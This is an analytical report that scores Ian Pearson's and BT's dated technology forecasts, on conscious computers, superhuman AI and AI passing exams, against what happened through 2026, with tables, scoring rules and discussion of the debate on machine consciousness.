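# Ian Pearson's dated predictions of conscious computers and brain links, scored against events

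## Who is Ian Pearson, what accuracy does he claim, and how can his forecasts be scored?

Ian Pearson works as a futurologist in the United Kingdom, forecasting how technology will develop and what people will do with it. He graduated from Queen's University Belfast and, according to Travolution's *Profile* of about 2005, spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems before he joined the telecoms company BT in 1985. He was BT's full-time futurologist from 1991 to 2007. He then founded Futurizon, which the World Academy of Art and Science, in *Pearson, Ian*, calls "a small futures institute". The Academy's biography credits him with eight books. A speakers' agency profile, *Ian Pearson*, lists two of them, *The Atlas of the Future* (1998) and *Business 2010* (2005, with Michael Lyons). He also writes a blog, Timeguide.

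Pearson has given dates for conscious computers, for AI systems passing school and university exams, and for direct links between brains and machines. He says about 85% of the forecasts he makes 10 to 15 years ahead come true. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can check those forecasts.

In a conversation with the website ITWales, excerpted in *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson* (2006), Pearson said that he and his colleagues watched for new research and asked what products several lines of research might jointly allow in a decade or so. They then discarded the products people would not want, using only "ordinary everyday common sense and some business intuition". He had started with computer models but found them of limited use because nobody ever knows all the variables. His dates are therefore judgements, not the output of a model that a reader could rerun.

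### The lists, and who wrote them

In January 1995 Pearson and Peter Cochrane, a colleague at BT Laboratories, published 200 forecasts in the trade journal *British Telecommunications Engineering*. *Back to the Future* (2025), a blog post by the telecoms software company Cerillion, reprints the issue. Many of the forecasts have a single year, such as 2011 for speech dialling or 2023 for three-dimensional video conferencing.

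BT kept revising the list. Around 2000 Cochrane described a calendar of forecasts running to 2040 in AFCEA's *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, which does not mention Pearson. Pearson alone wrote the version in BT's technical journal. That paper, *Technology Timeline* (Pearson, 2000), set out what life might look like by 2020. BT put an interactive timeline online at about the same time, and Chase recommended it in *The future according to BT* as a projection of "likely developments". Another edition followed in 2001.

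The fullest of these documents, *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), lists several hundred developments under 18 headings, from artificial intelligence to wearable technology. Each has a window, the span of years in which the editors expected it. The earlier windows, all of which have now closed, are five years long and overlap (2006–2010, 2008–2012, and so on up to 2016–2020). The later ones are whole decades, from the 2020s to the 2050s.

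Neither editor signed individual entries, so the 2005 timeline can only be scored as joint work. The editors listed the previous BT timeline first among their sources, and some entries were carried over from one edition to the next with new dates. The forum discussion *Is the 'Technology Timeline Whitepaper' accurate?*, from around 2002, reproduces much of the 2001 edition's AI section. In that edition, a computer virus aimed at toys was due in 2002, and software agents that do people's shopping were due in 2003. The 2005 timeline moved both to 2006–2010. A few entries were moved earlier, such as location devices implanted in pets, which went from 2015 to 2008–2012. Forecasters are right to revise their predictions, but the hit rate then depends on which edition one scores.

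The rest of the record is Pearson's own and much more scattered. For example, Burrows (2005), in *Conventional telecoms is obsolete*, reported that Pearson told a conference in Sandton, South Africa, in May 2005 that conventional telecommunications would cease to exist in about 20 years. Forecasts like this reach the public through a journalist's paraphrase, and the date is often a round number of years from the day of the talk.

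### The accuracy claim and its wording

In August 2005, BT announced a new edition of its timeline in *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* and reported "an accuracy rate of between 80-90%" for the first edition, from the early 1990s. If that first timeline reached as far ahead as the 1995 list did, the figure can only have covered the predictions that had come due by 2005. BT cited text messages, email spam and web search engines as successes. An engineer sent the first text message in December 1992, and web search engines were running by 1994, so if BT meant the January 1995 list, two of its three examples already existed when the forecasters wrote it. The predictions would deserve more credit if they came from an earlier edition.

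In *The Future is 30 Years Away*, posted on Timeguide on 23 April 2010, Pearson wrote that in areas "driven by basic technological progress", a forecaster with experience can get "85-90% of it about right at the ten year horizon". In another interview after he left BT, he said that 85 to 90 percent over ten years was "certainly achievable". By February 2018 he was claiming a success rate for his own forecasts, which IFLScience's *Are Humans Really On The Brink Of Achieving Immortality?* (2018) reported as 85 percent "when looking 10-15 years ahead".

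The number hardly changed in thirteen years, but its meaning changed considerably. It was first given as a rate for a BT document, then as what a skilled forecaster can achieve in certain fields, and finally as Pearson's own success rate. The final version also had a 50% longer horizon and dropped the words "about right". None of these statements came with a list of the forecasts counted, a tally of hits and misses, or a rule for deciding which were which. If Pearson ever published such a tally, neither BT's announcement nor the journalists who repeated the figure cited it.

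Pearson came closest to reviewing his own record in the 2010 post. He wrote that mobile phones had advanced far beyond expectations, that memory, storage and processing speed were about where he had expected, and that bandwidth and AI were behind. He conceded that few people had foreseen the impact of satellite navigation before the mid-1990s. Apple had just launched the iPad, and Pearson said that he and others had been talking about a coffee-table tablet since 1991, that it had taken "a bit longer than we thought", and that the trend would need another decade to catch up fully with early-1990s expectations. He still concluded that technology over the period had mostly "rolled out more or less as we thought it would".

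Pearson can count a forecast as about right when it names the right kind of thing but gets the date badly wrong. He came close to saying this when he described new products as "well expected in terms of kind", with only the specifics varying. That is a defensible way to judge a futurologist whose clients want to know what is coming. But a date is one of the specifics, and it is hard to read his claim of accuracy "10-15 years ahead" as ignoring dates.

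### What outside checks have found

Few outsiders have revisited the old lists. In 2025, Cerillion reviewed nine of the 200 forecasts from 1995, all chosen by the company and all about telecoms or computing. It gave no overall score, but a rough one can be worked out from its findings.

One of the nine predictions clearly came true. Cochrane and Pearson expected computers faster than 10 teraflops (ten trillion arithmetic operations a second) in 2004, and IBM's ASCI White reached that speed three years early. Whether three others came true depends on how generously one reads them. They expected people to retrieve information at home in natural language by 2005; the search engine Ask Jeeves offered a flawed version in 1996, while Siri, the first such system to catch on widely, arrived in 2011. Their prediction that many scattered people would share a virtual space by 2005 came true only if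 one counts the online world Second Life, which doesn't require headsets. A Scottish firm demonstrated three-dimensional video conferencing in 2021, two years ahead of the forecast, although Cerillion considers the technology still experimental. The other five predictions missed their dates, including virtual reality in living rooms (forecast for 1999) and a single personal number for all of someone's phones and accounts (forecast for 2009).

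That makes the score one in nine on a strict reading and four in nine on a generous one. Neither figure is a good guide to the other 191 forecasts. Cerillion also lists several broader forecasts from the same article that it considers fulfilled, such as online shopping as the norm and widespread distance learning, so a different nine could have scored far better.

An older check is even rougher and less favorable to Pearson. *Re: New Scientist Note: Singularity by 2010?*, a mailing-list reply that seems to date from 2002, estimated that about a third of his entries for 2002 and 2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations or small projects. Its writer also thought that none of the first ten medical entries in a 1997 edition, all due by 2001, had happened on any wide scale. More recently, *Prediction vs reality*, a blog post by the market-research company GWI, named Pearson among the forecasters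 who had wrongly expected headsets to replace smartphones by 2025.

The best-known comparable case is Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, on the grounds that 115 of 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the rate is 78%. An independent blogger then regraded the list Diamandis had used and put the accuracy at 7%.

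A gap that wide must come from the scoring rules, because disagreement about what happened in the world couldn't account for it. A grader can raise the score through choices that each seem small, such as accepting a laboratory demonstration when the forecast was about everyday use, forgiving a few years' delay, reading a vague sentence in light of later events, or giving credit for things that already existed.

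The choice of questions matters as much. The same blogger scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, but Caplan had mostly made very conservative predictions, often by betting against other people's bold ones. A more lenient review on the blog Cold Takes found that Isaac Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%. Its writer thought such records looked fine but admitted that no clear benchmark separates a fine score from a bad one. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that scoring is also hard because forecasters rarely say how confident they are and there is usually no simple baseline method to compare them with.

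### Rules for scoring the 2005 timeline

The remedy is to set the scoring rules before looking at the results. The rules here are to use the dates given in the 2005 timeline and to count actual events up to 6 December 2026.

| Label | Meaning | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| On time | It happened by the end of the window and was not already true in August 2005 | World population reaches 7 billion, 2008–2012 |
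| Late | It happened after the window closed | Supercomputers above 1 exaflops, 2011–2015 |
| Not happened | The window has closed and the event has not occurred | Helium-3 mining on the Moon, 2016–2020 |
| Not yet due | The window is still open | First manned mission to Mars, 2020s |
| Cannot be scored | The wording is too vague, or no agreed test exists | Lifestyle brands dominate, 2006–2010 |

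An event that happens before its window opens still counts as on time. The hit rate is the number of on-time entries divided by the number that were on time, late or did not happen, excluding all other entries. The August 2005 condition removes entries like "Simple quantum computer, 4 Qubits", which has a window of 2008–2012 although researchers at IBM and Stanford had run a seven-qubit machine in 2001. The forum members had noticed similar entries in the 2001 edition, and one guessed that the next edition would claim them as "hits".

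The exaflops forecast shows how the scoring rules apply. An exaflops is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) arithmetic operations a second, so the wording is clear and the forecast can be checked against supercomputer rankings. It was far from true in 2005. Cerillion puts the fastest machine of 2004 at around 70 teraflops, so the forecast required a speed-up of about 14,000 times. When the forecast period ended at the close of 2015, the leading machine, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about 34 petaflops, roughly a thirtieth of the target. The first machine to pass one exaflops on the standard ranking test was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in May 2022. An earlier Oak Ridge machine reached that speed in 2018 with less precise arithmetic, but that was also after 2015.

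The entry is therefore late by more than six years on the standard test. A grader who considers only what was forecast, and not when, would call it correct. That view has some merit, since the machines did arrive and the editors had foreseen an enormous rise in speed. But six years would have mattered to a planner in 2005 who had to decide when to budget for one. Counting late entries separately from those that never happened shows both that the machines arrived and that the forecast date was wrong.

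### "Just saying they are possible"

One objection to scoring the 2005 timeline at all is that it was meant to prompt discussion. In the introduction, which Neild signed, the editors wrote of their entries, "We are just saying they are possible". They added that companies often used the timeline to start workshops and brainstorms, and they invited readers to ask whether each entry's date was too soon or too late.

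A list of mere possibilities could not have an accuracy rate, because an entry that says only that something could happen by 2015 isn't refuted if it doesn't happen. Yet BT quoted 80–90% accuracy for an earlier timeline in the announcement that launched this one. The editors were also inconsistent, referring to "what we are predicting will happen" in the sentence just before the caveat. Pearson had been plainer five years earlier, when he wrote in his journal article that one can anticipate what will be possible and when it is "likely to happen". He also told ITWales that his team discarded ideas people would not take up, which would have been pointless if possibility were the only test.

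Futurists have a better version of this defence. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines, 2009) defines a prediction as a claim that something will or will not happen by a given date, and a forecast as a claim about how likely it is within some period. One miss doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but many forecasts can be checked together. If someone gives a hundred events an 85% chance each, about 85 of them should occur. But the entries in the 2005 timeline give only an event and a window, with no probabilities, so the natural reading is that the editors expected each event by the end of its window.

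The timeline's addendum has to be scored differently. It lists wild cards, shocks that "could happen almost anytime", and gives only the earliest date at which the editors thought each could occur. Such a date is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Self-aware machine intelligence has an earliest date of 2015, so its absence that year was not a miss. The addendum also lists a global epidemic, aided by high-speed travel and dense populations, with an earliest date of 2020. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020, but by the same rule Pearson gets no credit for it.

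## Did a conscious, superhuman computer arrive when he said it would?

Pearson's boldest forecast appeared three months before the 2005 timeline. He told the Observer it was "possible to make a conscious computer with superhuman levels of intelligence before 2020", but added that not everyone agreed. AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) relayed the interview on 22 May.

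That sentence contains two claims, one about intelligence and one about consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and an examiner can test a machine for it. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be thirsty or in pain, and there is no accepted test for it. Pearson often treated the two as one, but they need separate scores.

### His dates, in order

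By 2002 Pearson had predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2015 and then design their own successors. Hal Finney quoted this prediction from a web page of Pearson's on 11 June that year, in the mailing-list reply *Re: New Scientist Note*. Finney also discussed a more extreme remark, in which Pearson seemed to promise a machine 50,000 million times smarter than a brain by 2010. Finney suspected a transcription error, so it would be unfair to score that remark.

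The Observer interview came next, followed by a lecture to telecoms engineers on 5 July 2005. In the lecture's abstract, *A Glimpse of the Future*, Pearson (2005) left out consciousness but was firmer about intelligence. Slashdot's *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC* (2006), a short summary of his ITWales conversation, gave 2015 again. Three years later, Pearson (2009) returned to conscious machines in *Wisdom received, over and out*, an article for Times Higher Education. His latest statement comes from an undated Business Insider interview, which mentions a Hyperloop test in May and remarks by Elon Musk in June that place it in mid-2016.

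| Stated | Forecast | Due | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2002 | Computers match humans in overall intelligence | 2015 | "will" |
| May 2005 | Conscious computer with superhuman intelligence | Before 2020 | "possible" |
| July 2005 | AI at superhuman levels | Before 2020 | "will" |
| September 2006 | First computers as smart as people | 2015 | "will", in a second-hand summary |
| June 2009 | Conscious machines, vastly more capable than humans | 2020 at the earliest | "possible" |
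| Mid-2016 | Computers gain consciousness | 2025, perhaps 2020 | "very feasible", in the interviewer's paraphrase |

Two other reports fit the pattern, but their dates are less certain. In the Travolution profile, from about 2005, Pearson predicted that machines "more intelligent than us" would take over both manual and brain work by 2015. Silicon Republic reported that he said at a BT press briefing that AI would be smarter than humans within ten years. That article is undated, so the exact deadline is unknown, though he spoke of 2015 as some way off.

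Pearson's predicted date for a conscious computer was about 15 years away in 2005, 11 years away in 2009 and nine years away in 2016. The date slipped by five years while eleven years passed. That is a better record than the familiar forecast that thinking machines are 20 years away, which is repeated every year, because Pearson's deadline came close enough to be missed.

Pearson said "will" about intelligence and "possible" about consciousness, and some coverage missed the distinction. Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* turned "possible" into something Pearson "thinks we'll see". BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005) stayed closer to his wording, saying a conscious computer "could be available by 2020". But "possible to make" is a stronger claim than "might happen". It means that engineers would know how to build a conscious computer by then, and if they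 didn't, the claim was wrong.

### A more cautious timeline

In August 2005, the same summer, Neild and Pearson published a timeline with much later dates for similar machines. They expected robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s, and an artificial brain and humanoid robots with "strong AI" in the 2040s. Even the earliest of these dates was at least ten years after the one in the Observer. Neild's influence may explain part of the gap, as may the difficulty of building robot bodies. But an artificial brain doesn't need a body, and Neild and Pearson put it at least 20 years after Pearson's conscious computer.

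The earlier dates remain only among the wild cards. Self-aware machine intelligence, computers that think like humans and computers superior to humans are all dated 2015, and networks that "become conscious and won't co-operate" are dated 2025. None of these counts as a hit or a miss. But Pearson had previously said computers would catch up by 2015, and the addendum changed that to the first year in which they might.

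Around 2010, in slides for the US Army's training command, Pearson expected conscious botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in 2012–2015, at least ten years earlier than the wild-card date for conscious networks. In the same slides, he dated an "optical brain" to 2017–2020.

### Why he thought 2020 was realistic

Pearson's argument started with growth in computing power. He told the Observer that Sony's new PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as the console it replaced, and he expected similar growth to continue. He also said he was one of the 30–40% of AI researchers who, by his estimate, saw nothing magical in the human brain. If the brain is a physical machine, a fast enough computer with the right structure should be able to do what the brain does.

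A conscious computer would also need the right structure, and in 2009 Pearson argued that this would come from neuroscience. Researchers could already monitor brain signals at millimetre resolution, and nanowires could measure signals from different parts of a single cell. He expected reverse engineering of the brain to expose the mechanisms of consciousness, which computer designers could then copy. Each advance would speed up the others, so progress would be exponential. He acknowledged that regulators might delay such machines until people could link their own brains to them.

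Pearson told the Observer that consciousness was "just another sense, effectively". He explained the idea more fully in a later post, Lifeboat Foundation's *Biomimetic insights for machine consciousness*. An ordinary sensor detects things in the world, but in his account a large group of neurons with feedback loops can also detect its own activity. The loops hold a signal briefly, like a short-term memory, which gives the system time "to sense the sensing process as it happens". He thought the neurons should be analogue, with continuously varying signals, because a digital machine would only simulate the process and not carry it out in real time.

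He therefore favoured analogue circuits, suspended in a gel, that would evolve rather than be designed by an engineer. This approach suited his background. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he had studied evolutionary hardware and software, and self-organisation, since 1989.

Developers built today's AI by running digital neural networks on ordinary chips and training them on enormous quantities of text and images, without having to reverse engineer the brain or evolve a circuit in gel. The training method, back-propagation, repeatedly works out how much each connection in the network contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly.

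Pearson was therefore right that more computing power would matter a great deal, but wrong about what else was needed. Some of his critics in 2006 underestimated the importance of computing power. One Slashdot commenter, David Stein, argued that AI was held back by a lack of understanding rather than of computing power, and that running existing models on future supercomputers could never produce artistic or sentient machines. Neural networks trained by back-propagation, already an old idea in 2006, now write, draw and compose with the help of vastly more computing power and data, and better architectures. Whether machines can be sentient is still an open question.

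### One per cent of a brain

Pearson put the PlayStation 3 at one per cent of the power of a human brain, and BetaNews quoted him as saying that the PlayStation 5 "will probably be as powerful as the human brain". That required a hundredfold increase over two console generations. The forecast was modest by his own trend, since two more 35-fold jumps would have given an increase of more than 1,200-fold.

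Sony advertised about 2 teraflops for the PlayStation 3. If that is 1% of a brain, a whole brain runs at about 200 teraflops. The PlayStation 5, released in November 2020, has a graphics chip rated at about 10.3 teraflops, or about 5% of the whole-brain figure.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Most of Sony's 2 teraflops came from the graphics chip, and the total included fixed operations that programmers could not use for general calculation. The main processor alone reached about 0.22 teraflops. On that basis, a brain needs 22 teraflops, and the PlayStation 5 reaches 47% of that. This second comparison makes Pearson's forecast look more accurate than it was, because it ignores the older console's graphics chip but counts the newer one's. The true ratio lies between the two, so the forecast missed by a factor of 2 to 20.

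Two entries in the 2005 timeline cannot be scored because there is no agreed speed for the human brain. The editors expected a supercomputer as fast as the brain in 2006–2010 and a desktop computer as fast in 2013–2017. If the brain runs at 200 teraflops, the supercomputer entry was on time, because IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that speed in late 2005. If it runs at 22 teraflops, that entry was already true when the editors wrote it. The desktop entry came true only at the lower figure, and only for a machine with more than one of the best graphics cards of 2017.

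A computer that matches the brain's rate of arithmetic still needs the right software, and in 2010 the owners of the fastest supercomputers had no program that could hold a conversation.

### Intelligence: missed in 2015 and in 2020

No computer had matched people in overall intelligence by 2015. The best systems of that year could label photographs and play old video games, but each did only what its developers had trained it to do.

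By the start of 2020, machines had beaten the world's best Go players, but this was superhuman ability at a single game. That summer OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject but became incoherent in longer pieces and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. It was clearly not superhuman in general, so the prediction in the lecture abstract, the firmest of Pearson's forecasts, failed.

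Five years later the gap was much smaller. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But the AI agents of 2025 usually made a mistake somewhere when left alone with a long, messy job. The best systems of late 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fall below a competent professional's standard on much ordinary paid work.

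Pearson's prediction of a computer "as smart as people" is best scored as about ten years late, although a strict grader could still require a machine that does everything a person can. Whether his "superhuman" prediction has come true depends on what the word means. Computers became better than people at many hard things several years after his deadline, but they aren't better at everything.

The 2005 timeline also lists expert systems surpassing average human learning and logic in 2011–2015. Current models beat the average person on most written tests of logic, so that half of the entry came true late. The learning half is doubtful, because the models don't pick up a new job over months as an employee does. "Human knowledge exceeded by machine knowledge" (2016–2020) cannot be scored, because in 2005 a search engine's index already held more than any one person knew. AI "imitating thinking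 processes of the brain" (2013–2017) cannot be scored either, because researchers had described neural networks that way for decades. The entry on mentally superior robots is not yet due.

### The objection about meaning

A week after Pearson's 2009 article, the magazine printed *Tongue-tied 2* (2009), a reply from Greg Michaelson of Edinburgh. He pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke had predicted in 1962 that AI would arrive by the mid-1990s, and that 47 years later it was still far off. He wrote that the central problem was "giving machines real-world semantics", so that they could build rich models of reality as people do. It baffled him that governments did not give the meaning of natural language the same priority as the Human Genome Project, and that universities were closing linguistics courses.

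Michaelson was right about the deadline. He also identified a weakness in Pearson's argument. Pearson went from brain scans to conscious machines without explaining how a machine would come to know what words refer to.

Language models have since overcome the practical part of Michaelson's objection. A model trained to predict the next word in billions of documents can answer questions about spilled drinks, broken promises and which of two boxes will fit inside the other. Researchers built such models without the theory of meaning that he thought they would need first.

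The model may still not understand any of this. The linguist Emily Bender has argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language and has no access to its meaning. Others reply that predicting text this well requires some internal model of the world the text describes. Newer systems also learn from images and video, so their words have some connection to things outside language. Michaelson's objection still raises a question about the nature of understanding, but it no longer gives much reason to expect machines to fail at language tasks.

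### Consciousness: experts on both sides

In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that nobody knows whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is disputed. He shows that experts differ widely. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of AI consciousness within a decade at about 25%. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, a quarter expected it within ten years and 70% by 2100. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all.

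In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to assess actual systems for consciousness. From each leading scientific theory of consciousness, they drew a list of indicators, features a conscious system should have if that theory is right. One theory, for example, requires a central workspace that broadcasts selected information to the rest of the system. They then examined how AI systems work and ignored what the systems say about themselves, because a model trained on human writing will talk like someone with feelings whether it has any or not. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technological barrier to building one.

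The method relies on theories that could all be wrong. The indicators also depend on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Seth rejects that assumption in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, a computer could have every indicator without being conscious.

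Schwitzgebel gives a more general reason for doubt. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, such as being unified, being available for reasoning and memory, and involving some awareness of itself. He argues that we can't learn which of these are essential through introspection, analysis of the concept, or any science likely in the near future. Without knowing that, no one can say which machines are conscious. Pearson's theory in effect picks one item from the list, since "sensing the sensing" is a kind of self-awareness. The theory may be right, but he offered no way to test it.

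His emphasis on feedback has some support. Some neuroscientists doubt that language models are conscious because signals pass through the models' layers in one direction, whereas in the mammalian brain they circulate in loops. However, a language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, and people disagree about whether that counts as a loop. His analogue machine would also avoid some well-known objections. Schwitzgebel says that two of the most prominent sceptics, John Searle and Roger Penrose, confined their doubts to standard 20th-century designs.

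The 2016 forecast that computers would gain consciousness by 2025 therefore cannot be scored. The 2005 and 2009 forecasts can be scored because each described a machine that was superhuman as well as conscious. No machine in 2020 had superhuman general intelligence, and engineers did not know how to build one, so both forecasts failed regardless of whether any machine was conscious. As far as anyone can tell, the conscious botnets forecast for 2012–2015 did not appear either.

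Pearson's own theory gives a firmer answer than the science does. In the Lifeboat Foundation post, he wrote that no digital neural network running an algorithm can become conscious, however intelligent it is. Every leading AI system of 2020, 2025 and 2026 is such a network, so if his theory is right, a conscious computer did not arrive when he predicted.

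## Did AI pass exams, write software and replace workers on his dates?

Pearson's predictions of conscious machines may never be scored, but anyone can check whether an AI has earned a degree or taken over programming. The AI section of the 2005 timeline has dozens of entries like these, so a grader could make Pearson look good or bad by choosing among them. To prevent that, this report scores all 14 entries in that section whose windows closed in 2017 or 2020, roughly 8 to 15 years after publication and close to the horizon of Pearson's accuracy claim. Elon University in North Carolina reprinted ten of the 14 in a list of changes that experts had thought highly likely, so at least some readers took them as more than possibilities.

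| Entry | Window | Score | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI imitates the brain's thinking processes | 2013–2017 | Cannot be scored | Researchers had described neural networks this way for decades |
| AI teachers get better results than most human teachers | 2013–2017 | Not happened | AI tutors have beaten classes only in short trials |
| AI starts being noticed as a source of redundancy | 2013–2017 | On time | A Japanese insurer replaced claims staff with AI in 2017 |
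| AI gains a degree | 2013–2017 | Not happened | No university has awarded one |
| Computers write most of their own software | 2013–2017 | Late | AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| AI students | 2013–2017 | Cannot be scored | No test of what makes an AI a student |
| Most software written by machine | 2013–2017 | Not happened | People wrote most of the software in use |
| AI gains a master's degree | 2016–2020 | Not happened | No university has awarded one |
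| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2016–2020 | Cannot be scored | A search index already held more than any person knew in 2005 |
| Electronic pets outnumber organic pets | 2016–2020 | Not happened | Bandai took almost 30 years to sell 100 million Tamagotchis; people keep several hundred million dogs |
| Electronic life form given basic rights | 2016–2020 | Not happened | Saudi Arabia called a robot a citizen but gave it no enforceable rights |
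| Artificial insects and small animals with artificial brains | 2016–2020 | Cannot be scored | No test of what counts as a brain; artificial neurons steered a robot cricket in the 1990s |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | Not happened | No parliament has seated an AI |
| Smart bacteria containing electronics and linked to the net | 2016–2020 | Not happened | Engineers have put bacteria inside electronics, not the reverse |

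Of the 14 entries, one was on time, one was late, eight have not happened and four cannot be scored, for a strict hit rate of one in ten scorable entries. Crediting the editors with all four unscorable entries and the doubtful cases of robot rights and smart bacteria would raise the score to only seven out of 14. The sample is small, so changing one verdict moves the strict rate by about ten points, and AI was probably harder to forecast than, say, population growth.

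The one successful prediction was easy to meet, since AI only had to "start being noticed". In January 2017, newspapers around the world reported that the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual Life was about to replace 34 claims staff with a system built on IBM's Watson. Those reports are enough to count the prediction as correct, although people had blamed computers in general for job losses long before 2005.

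The verdict on robot rights depends on Sophia, a talking humanoid made by Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen, but the government never set out what the robot was entitled to. This seems too weak to count, because no court would enforce the robot's rights and a company owns it. Earlier that year the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" in law, but the Commission did not take up the idea.

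There have been similar stunts in politics. At Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton with an AI version of himself that was supposed to shape his policies, and won 179 votes. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister named a chatbot, Diella, as minister for public procurement. A minister arguably outranks an ordinary member of parliament, but nobody elected Diella, and the appointment came almost five years after Pearson's deadline.

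The bacteria prediction came closer to being fulfilled than it sounds. In 2018, engineers at MIT built a swallowable capsule holding bacteria that lit up when exposed to blood in a pig's stomach. A chip in the capsule detected the light and sent the result to a phone. The bacteria themselves contained no electronics, so the prediction fails as written.

"AI students" is the vaguest of the 14 entries. In late 2017 a robotic head called Bina48 completed a course on the philosophy of love at a university in California, so the entry is a hit if one course is enough.

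### Exams: a late start, then a fast climb

Under the 2005 timeline, AI would pass a GCSE, the exam British pupils take at about 16, in 2008–2012 and an A level, the usual university entrance exam, in 2011–2015. It would earn a degree in 2013–2017, a master's in 2016–2020, and a PhD and a Nobel Prize in the 2020s.

Pearson had already given the BBC similar dates, which Wakefield (2002) reported in *Peering into the future* on 18 January of that year. Pearson predicted that the first robot would pass its GCSEs by 2010, followed by A levels and then a degree at intervals of a few years. He said it would more likely print its answers than speak them, because speaking would probably break the exam rules.

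*Robot stars 'will be the top earners by 2010'*, Derbyshire's newspaper article on the 2001 edition, gave different dates, with machines passing a GCSE by 2006, earning a PhD by 2015 and winning a Nobel Prize in 2018. The BBC's dates are safer to score because they fit the 2005 timeline and come with direct quotations from Pearson.

He also told the BBC that by 2006 it would be "quite possible" to ask a robot general questions it had not seen before and get a response. Taken literally, this was already true. In 1993 MIT had put START on the web, a program that answers questions in plain English. If Pearson meant answers good enough for an exam, as the context suggests, he was too early. Even in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it was answering trivia questions.

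On the day the BBC article appeared, Techdirt's *Predicting The Future* (2002) complained that none of the predictions was hard to come up with, since most came from science fiction or from projecting current talk a few years ahead. That is fair about the idea of a robot passing exams, but predicting when it would happen was hard.

No exam board or university has given an AI any of these qualifications in the ordinary way, and British exam boards treat AI-written answers as malpractice. A strict grader would therefore mark the whole series of predictions wrong for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Asking when AI could do the work is more informative.

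Japan's Todai Robot was the most serious early attempt to pass exams. The National Institute of Informatics began the project in 2011, hoping to get a program into the University of Tokyo. In 2013 the program scored below the national average on a mock university entrance test. In 2015 it scored 511 out of 950, against an average of 416, and in 2016 it reached 525. The team then set aside the goal of getting into Tokyo because the program could not understand text well enough to improve much further.

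Those results come close to meeting the A-level forecast, whose deadline was the end of 2015. But the test was multiple choice, and the team had built separate software for different subjects. General systems did far worse. In a contest that ended in early 2016, the best of several hundred programs got 59% on multiple-choice science questions for American 13- and 14-year-olds.

Language models changed this abruptly. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in several Advanced Placement exams, including biology and US history. American pupils take these exams, which include written answers, at about 18, and British universities accept them in place of A levels. But GPT-4 got only 2 out of 5 in English literature.

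University work followed within months. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers under the names of 33 invented psychology students, without telling the markers. The markers did not flag 94% of the scripts, and on average they graded GPT-4's work half a classification above that of real students. The exams were online and unsupervised, and GPT-4 did worse than the students in the final-year module, so the experiment shows that it could write degree-standard exam answers but not that it could complete a whole degree.

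In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while experts with doctorates averaged about 70%. A PhD requires an original contribution to knowledge, which AI now makes in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October and seemed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

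| Qualification | Window | AI did work of that standard | Delay after window closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE | 2008–2012 | Early 2023, with written answers | About 10 years |
| A level | 2011–2015 | March 2023 | About 7 years |
| Degree | 2013–2017 | Mid-2023, in exam papers | 5 to 6 years |
| Master's | 2016–2020 | September 2024, in science questions | Nearly 4 years |
| PhD | 2020s | 2026, in mathematics | None |

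The delay shrinks at every step. The editors expected AI to take at least eight years to progress from GCSE to PhD, but on written work it took about three. Counting from Todai Robot's multiple-choice results would make it 11 years, so the finding depends on excluding a system whose own builders thought it could not read properly. Excluding it seems right to me, but that is a judgement about scoring.

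Pearson pictured a robot moving up through school like a pupil, with a few years between exams. Developers instead train a language model on revision guides, textbooks and research papers all at once, so the stages that take a person a decade arrived almost together. His date for the Nobel Prize has not yet come. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize rewarded work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, but it went to two of the people behind the system.

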